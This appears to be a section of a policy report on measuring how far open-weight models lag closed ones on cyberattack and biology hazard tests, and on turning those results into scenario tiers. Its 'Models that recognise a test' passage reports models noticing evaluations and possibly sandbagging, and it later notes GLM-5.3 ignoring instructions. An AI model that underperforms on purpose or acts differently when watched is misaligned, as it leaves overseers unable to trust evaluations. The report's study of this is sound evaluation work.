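An error in a test score causes an error in the estimated lag between closed and open-weight models. Suppose closed models gain two points a month on a test, and an open-weight model's true score is 50, which closed models reached five months earlier. If a poor setup gives the open-weight model 46 instead, its lag appears to be seven months. If the open-weight score is right but every closed model's score is four points too low, the lag appears to be three months.

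#### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example by choosing good prompts and tools, and even small choices affect the results. CAISI used Z.AI's recommended prompt for mathematics questions, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. A fall from 97% to 90% would divide the odds of success by 3.6, which is about 220 points on CAISI's scale and more than the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 in May. The overall score would move by much less, because the prompt affects only one of the areas that CAISI combines.

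CAISI checked its setup for GLM-5.2 by reproducing the scores that Z.AI had published for two science and mathematics benchmarks. It could not do the same for hacking because Z.AI had published no cyber scores. When a developer doesn't publish its scores, other people's measurements can therefore be less reliable too.

Testers usually know the leading closed models better, so poor elicitation of other models probably makes published estimates of their lag in cyber capabilities somewhat too long. The refusals that CAISI left in GLM-5.2 probably mattered less, at least for exploit writing, where the model refused none of the tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

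#### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some might deliberately underperform in response, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

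OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. It also found that its models, starting with o3, reasoned more about their situation after training meant to improve their capabilities.

The evidence that models distort capability tests is weaker. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will distort an alignment evaluation even if it has no plan to deceive, but to distort a capability test it must fail at something it could do. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of UK AISI's findings, says that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that there was no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. Those findings date from 2025, and models may have changed since. Bengio and colleagues make it a research priority to develop tests that still work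 on models that do this, and to give independent testers secure access.

Test awareness could also raise a score. A model that recognises a simulated company network might attack it more readily because no real company would be harmed. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in the cyber tests behind the published lags.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help testers tell a deliberate failure from a real limit, as Charnock and colleagues note. However, UK AISI's pre-release tests suggest that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Open-weight models are easier to check because testers can examine their internal workings and retrain them to bring out hidden abilities. If closed models deliberately fail more often than open-weight models, or testers catch it less often, the measured lag between the two will be too short.

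The table shows the likely direction of each error.

| Source of error | Score it affects | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Less tuning of the test setup for open-weight models | Open-weight, too low | Too long |
| No retraining for the task, which an attacker could do | Open-weight, too low | Too long |
| Refusals counted as failures | Mostly closed, too low | Too short |
| Too little time with a closed model before release | Closed, usually too low | Too short |
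| Deliberate underperformance | Probably closed, too low | Too short |
| A test that has become too easy | Both, close to the maximum | Too short |
| Training on public tests | Probably open-weight, too high | Too short |

More of these errors shorten the lag than lengthen it, but published lags may not be too short overall, because the errors differ in size. For example, the first error was very large when the Japanese institute initially ran GLM-5.3 with the wrong settings.

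### Why cyber data improved faster than biological data

Public data on the hacking ability of open-weight models improved greatly during 2026. By the end of October, three groups of official testers had published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, two had published them for GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI had a cyber index that covered both open-weight and closed models. Outsiders can now compare results and notice when one looks wrong.

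Hacking is easier to test than biology because a program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, while experts have to write and often grade questions about laboratory work. ExploitBench is cheap to run in full, and it can be public because the software flaws it uses are already known. Security companies also pay for some of the testing, partly to advertise their own products. Fewer biology companies have that incentive, so biology testing depends more on non-profits, governments and the AI developers themselves.

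The most informative biological tests are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial of mid-2025 models in February 2026. Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by about the same length of time, so by the time a trial of a closed model appears, an open-weight model may already match it.

Written biology tests are much quicker than laboratory trials, and SecureBio already runs them on open-weight and closed models. Scoring the accuracy of each leading open-weight model soon after its release, with refusals removed, would cost far less than a laboratory trial and would show how far these models lag in biological knowledge.

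## How can tiers be built from the data that exist?

Published tests can now support a tier for cyberattack, but part of the scale for biology has to be left open. The cyber example below uses two tests that more than one institute has run, the 32-step range "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench.

### A cyber tier for August 2026

The hazard is an attack on a small, weakly defended company network by someone who already has a foothold in it. Three levels describe how well a model must perform:

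| Level | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Occasional break-in | Finish the range in at least one of ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run |
| Reliable break-in | Finish it in at least six of ten runs, with the same limit |
| Break-in plus exploits | Meet the reliable bar, and run its own code on at least one of the 41 ExploitBench targets |

Lee and Brumley (2026) explain in *ExploitBench* that older tests counted a crash as a successful exploit, which hid where models got stuck on the way to controlling the target. Their benchmark divides that path into stages, so someone defining a tier can choose any stage as the threshold.

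For each level, the coder then finds the most open route by which people can get such a model. The routes run from the developer alone, through vetted users and a public service with safeguards, to download. On 15 August 2026 the entries were:

| Level | Most open route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional break-in | Download | Kimi K3 finished one run in ten |
| Reliable break-in | Public service with safeguards | The best closed models finished six or seven runs in ten |
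| Break-in plus exploits | Public service with safeguards | The best closed models ran their own code on 20 targets on average, and Kimi K3 on none |

UK AISI and CAISI describe the closed models that finished the range as publicly released, but tested them with system-level safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would get less help than the table suggests. The bar of one target is also low. The security company Bugcrowd reports that GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy access to, achieved full code execution on two flaws, so it would pass that bar but fail a bar of ten.

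Two weeks later the download entries needed revision. On 15 August Z.AI had not yet released GLM-5.3's weights. Once it did, anyone with the hardware could run a model that later executed its own code on seven targets in the Japanese institute's test. But GLM-5.3 has no range score, so a coder can't say whether it breaks in reliably, and the two upper levels change from "no tested downloadable model" to "unknown". AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. That makes an occasional break-in on the range very likely, but it is little evidence about whether the model would break in on six runs out of ten.

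Levels based on ten runs are also noisy. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of passing the "occasional" bar, and one with a true rate of 65% has a 25% chance of missing the "reliable" bar. Thirty runs would cut the standard error for the stronger model from about 15 percentage points to 9, and would cost about $1,400 at the price UK AISI estimated for GLM-5.2. Until those runs are done, the coder should record the counts (one in ten, six in ten) next to the level.

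### The same date on a general index

A general-benchmark tier, again for downloadable models, could have three categories: level with the frontier (a lag under three months), close behind (three to nine months) and far behind (over nine months). Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Intelligence Index and about 5.3 months behind on the preliminary Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a coder would rate it level with the frontier using the first index and close behind using the second.

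"Close behind" describes open-weight models better than "level with the frontier" does. It suggests that they had roughly the abilities of closed models from early 2026, before the April jump in hacking, which is not far from what Kimi K3 could do. "Level with the frontier" would lead readers to expect a downloadable model to break into networks about as often as the best closed ones, but it did so in one run out of ten.

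Neither entry changes when GLM-5.3 becomes available for download, because it and Kimi K3 have the same score on the Intelligence Index. Observers can easily misjudge one model's skills by looking at another's. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would speed up threats, and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to execute code on any target. But GLM-5.3, a different model, turned out to have the skill that Kimi K3 lacked.

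The hazard tier also records how much of a head start defenders had. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted defenders in April, and according to Fasano and colleagues they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months later, Z.AI released the weights of a model with comparable scores on exploit writing. The tier shows this as a change in access from "vetted users" to "download", which a general index doesn't record.

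### The same exercise for biology

Three levels for biology could be:

| Level | What the model must do | Downloadable models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written expertise | Outscore expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Very probably reached, since summer 2025 |
| Practical help | Make novices at least twice as likely to finish core laboratory tasks | Unknown |
| New threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Probably not reached |

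The "probably not" in the last row is inferred from closed models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a few weeks later, exceeded none of the company's warning scores for new threats, and there is no evidence that any downloadable model was more capable.

The accurate entry for practical help is "unknown." The one large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and its results are compatible with an effect above or below the threshold of two, so it doesn't settle the question even for those models. Open-weight models do well on written tests, but that isn't enough to enter "download," because the tests don't measure help with laboratory work. The trial doesn't justify entering "nobody" either, since it was inconclusive and didn't include newer models.

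A general index would easily fill the cell. On CAISI's overall scale, the entry for GLM-5.2 would be "six months behind", which looks more precise than "unknown" but gives almost no information about hazardous biology.

Some published tiers for biology avoid blanks by combining several factors in one label. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) bases its tiers on capability, accessibility and possible consequences. It puts data analysis and library screening in the low tier, and laboratory work by AI agents in the high tier because the risk of that work grows with the system's autonomy. The paper presents the tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not as a validated score. They may work well for that purpose, but in a scenario, a reader who saw a capability move up a tier couldn't tell whether the models had improved or more people had gained access.

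### Carrying a range through the scenarios

When a variable is "unknown", it is better for planners to keep both ends of its range and check whether they lead to different decisions. This is better than dropping the variable or entering a middle value. If the range runs from "nobody" to "anyone", the middle is something like "vetted users only", and no evidence points to that outcome.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides numbers for such a check. It models attacks by individuals or very small groups as a chain of six quantities: how many people there are of each type, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would then die. A simulation draws each quantity from a range, so the result reflects the uncertainty in all six.

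Righetti then compares the world with and without a capability threshold. To meet the threshold, a trial must find that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise influenza, and an expert panel must rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Crossing it raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%.

Suppose a planner is considering a measure, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, and assumes for illustration that it would halve the expected deaths. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. The yearly benefit would then be:

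| | Threshold not crossed | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Benefit of halving them | about $8 billion | about $58 billion |
| Benefit at the low end of the range | about $0.6 billion | about $5 billion |

A measure that costs $500 million a year is worth it in every case, so the planner can leave the capability as "unknown". If the measure costs $20 billion a year, it is worth it under the central estimates only when models have crossed the threshold, so the planner needs two versions of the scenario.

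The absolute figures are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the yearly chance of an epidemic after crossing the threshold. The ratio seems steadier. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters reviewed the report, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. That is a factor of six, compared with nearly seven in Righetti's estimate. But they were reviewing Righetti's model, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

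A planner who needs two versions of the biology entry can write both for just one of GO-Science's five scenarios, AI "Wild West", where the entry matters most. In that scenario, access is wide open and general capability is middling. Writing it once with practical help available to anyone and once without gives six scenarios instead of ten. Everything else in the pair stays the same, so if a policy works in one version and fails in the other, the difference is due to biology. Spreading the two values over the existing five scenarios would take less work, but the planner couldn't separate the effect of biology from the effects of the other variables.

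### Three designs compared

Tiers could use a general index alone, dangerous capabilities alone, or a general index with separate hazard thresholds wherever tests exist. The table assumes two hazards (cyber and biology), three levels for each diffusion variable, and four other scenario variables with two outcomes each, which make 16 combinations.

| Design | Diffusion variables | Possible scenarios | Pairs of outcomes to check |
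|---|---|---|---|
| General index only | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities only | 2 | 144 | 81 |
| General index plus hazard thresholds | 3 | 432 | 123 |

The last column counts the comparisons needed to find incoherent combinations by checking every outcome against every outcome of the other variables, as GO-Science did. Going from the simplest design to the fullest multiplies the scenarios by nine but the comparisons by only about 2.6. Choosing a handful of scenarios from the hundreds that remain after that is harder.

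A general index is the easiest option to maintain, because several organisations score most major models within weeks. It is probably the right choice for a set of tiers about jobs or economic growth. But planners who care about hacking or pathogens have to guess at those capabilities from the index, and in August 2026 the guess for hacking depended heavily on the choice of index.

Building tiers only from dangerous capabilities gives entries that correspond to the thresholds companies act on. However, half of the biology column would currently be guesswork, and any hazard nobody has listed would be missing. Each added hazard also triples the number of scenarios.

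The combined design keeps the index as the general background and adds a hazard only where a test can support an entry. In 2026, cyber gets a full set of levels and biology gets a range. The main drawback is extra bookkeeping, and there is some double counting because CAISI's overall score includes cyber. The coder also has to avoid deleting odd combinations too quickly. "Far behind overall but able to write exploits" is plausible, since post-training raised GLM-5.3's exploit writing far more than its academic knowledge.

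Planners can avoid most of the 432 scenarios by building the set on the general index and adding the hazard entries to each scenario as notes. They then split a scenario only where the hazard changes a decision, as with the expensive measure above. This seems the best choice for a set that serves several departments. A team with a single question about cyber would do better with a cyber tier alone.

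### Estimating a threshold from a general score

When a model has a general score but no hazard test, a coder can estimate the chance that it would pass. The formula that Epoch AI uses to predict benchmark scores also works for passing a threshold:

*P*(pass) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is still the model's general score but *D* is now the score at which half of models pass. The coder would estimate *D* and the slope *α* from models that have both an index score and a test result.

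The following numbers are illustrative. If a hacking threshold has *D* = 158 and *α* = 0.4, which corresponds to models' hacking ability differing from their general ability by around four months of progress, Kimi K3's preliminary ECI of 155.5 gives σ(0.4 × (155.5 − 158)) = σ(−1), or 27%. The ends of its 90% interval, 153.9 and 158.2, give 16% and 52%, so the entry would be "about one in four, possibly one in two".

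A cheap, partial test can sharpen the estimate. Suppose the model passes a test that is passed by 80% of models with the ability and 20% of those without it. This result multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by four, from 0.37 to 1.47, which raises the probability from 27% to about 60%.

The tier depends on whether any downloadable model passes, so the top-ranked model's chance of passing is too low an estimate. If five models each had a 27% chance and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 79%. An error in *D* affects all five, so their results are not independent, and the true figure lies between 27% and 79%.

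This method gives equal chances to models with equal general scores, so it would have missed the difference between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It works worst for models whose post-training focused on one skill. Biology estimates also have little data behind them, because few open-weight models have accuracy scores. Coders should mark these entries as estimates and replace them when test results are available.

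Epoch AI's separate cyber index allows a more direct comparison, because its specialised indexes use the same scale as its general one. A model with 160 on cyber and 155 overall does as well on hacking tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. The five-point difference measures how much better it is at hacking than is typical for its general score.

### Asking experts for conditional forecasts

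Experts can also forecast what would follow if a test had a certain result. The largest such exercise is the 2025 study in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

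Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either by accident or on purpose. They then revised the estimate for thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities and for several protective measures. These are the experts' median answers:

| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
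| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row matters most for a diffusion tier. The package of measures included a requirement that frontier models stay closed, so the 0.4% forecast can't be applied to a world in which people can download the capable model. In that world, most of the protection would have to come from screening.

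The study has a serious weakness in its timing. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team on the VCT until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists, they found that o3 had already matched the best one in April 2025. Some participants may have reasoned that if AI could do this by early 2026, it must be advancing far faster than they believed in every other way too. If so, the rise to 1.5% partly reflects their surprise as well as the danger of good answers about virology.

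A later survey gives some reason to doubt the 1.5% figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 60 superforecasters or biosecurity experts and 17 virologists around the time of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. By then o3 had met the VCT condition, which was supposed to multiply the risk by five, yet the median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. However, the respondents were different people from the earlier forecasters, and some may not have known about o3.

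The same survey tested how well forecasters predict such trials. These are the median forecasts for the share of novices who would finish the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, though with only 17 of them the ranking could be partly chance. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

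Parry and colleagues also asked about future trials. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk, whereas a written test result multiplied it by five in the earlier study. A coder should prefer forecasts that depend on laboratory results, because those results are closer to the hazard and because Parry's respondents had just seen how wrong their guesses were.

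Respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Even the 2030 figure is less than double the 6.6% who succeeded with the internet alone, and the "practical help" level requires a doubling. These forecasts are weak grounds for a coder to replace "unknown" with "probably not reached", because the same people had expected 27% a few months earlier and their new figures are close to the one result they had seen. Planners can better use the forecasts to see how much the unknown entry matters. Forecasts of very rare events like these can't be checked for many years.

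### Rules for keeping the entries usable

Outsiders should be able to check whether a model has reached the threshold. ExploitBench allows this because a program scores the attempts and a public leaderboard collects the results, which Epoch AI uses. A company's announcement that its model has reached "Critical" is also useful but belongs in a separate column for verdicts. Someone also has to read the logs of a successful run, because a model can pass in a way that doesn't count. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular.

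Each entry needs both the date people could first get the model and the date the evidence appeared. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, CAISI's assessment on 17 September and the Japanese institute's results on 30 October. "August 2026, as known in August" and "August 2026, as known in November" are therefore different entries. A scenario team that overwrites the earlier entry loses the record of how long after release the evidence tends to appear.

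The entry should also state the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools available, and whether safeguards were on. For example, Kimi K3 finishes the range when given ten attempts of 100 million tokens each, but it might not with only one attempt.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or manner of release. Coders can use the same list to decide when to reassess a model's tier. By that rule, GLM-5.3 needed new cyber entries on the day it was released, although it had the same base model as GLM-5.2.

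A test needs replacing before every good model passes it. Epoch AI calculates a specialised index for a model only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field, and a coder can use those limits as a warning. When the best models pass 95%, the coder should add a harder test and run both tests on several of the same models, so that old and new entries stay comparable. Epoch AI may also change the two models that set the scale for its general scores, so the coder should save the index version with each score.

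Before changing a measure, planners should check whether the change would alter any decision. In mid-August 2026, both the general index and the cyber tier supported faster patching of company networks, because a downloadable model that breaks in once in ten runs is reason enough. They differed on whether an attacker without access to a closed model could write a full browser exploit. The Intelligence Index suggested this was possible from mid-July, but the tests supported that conclusion only from the end of August. The six-week difference matters a great deal to an agency that issues security warnings, but not to a team writing scenarios for 2030. The lack of biology results is a bigger problem for that team, and choosing a different index won't fix it.
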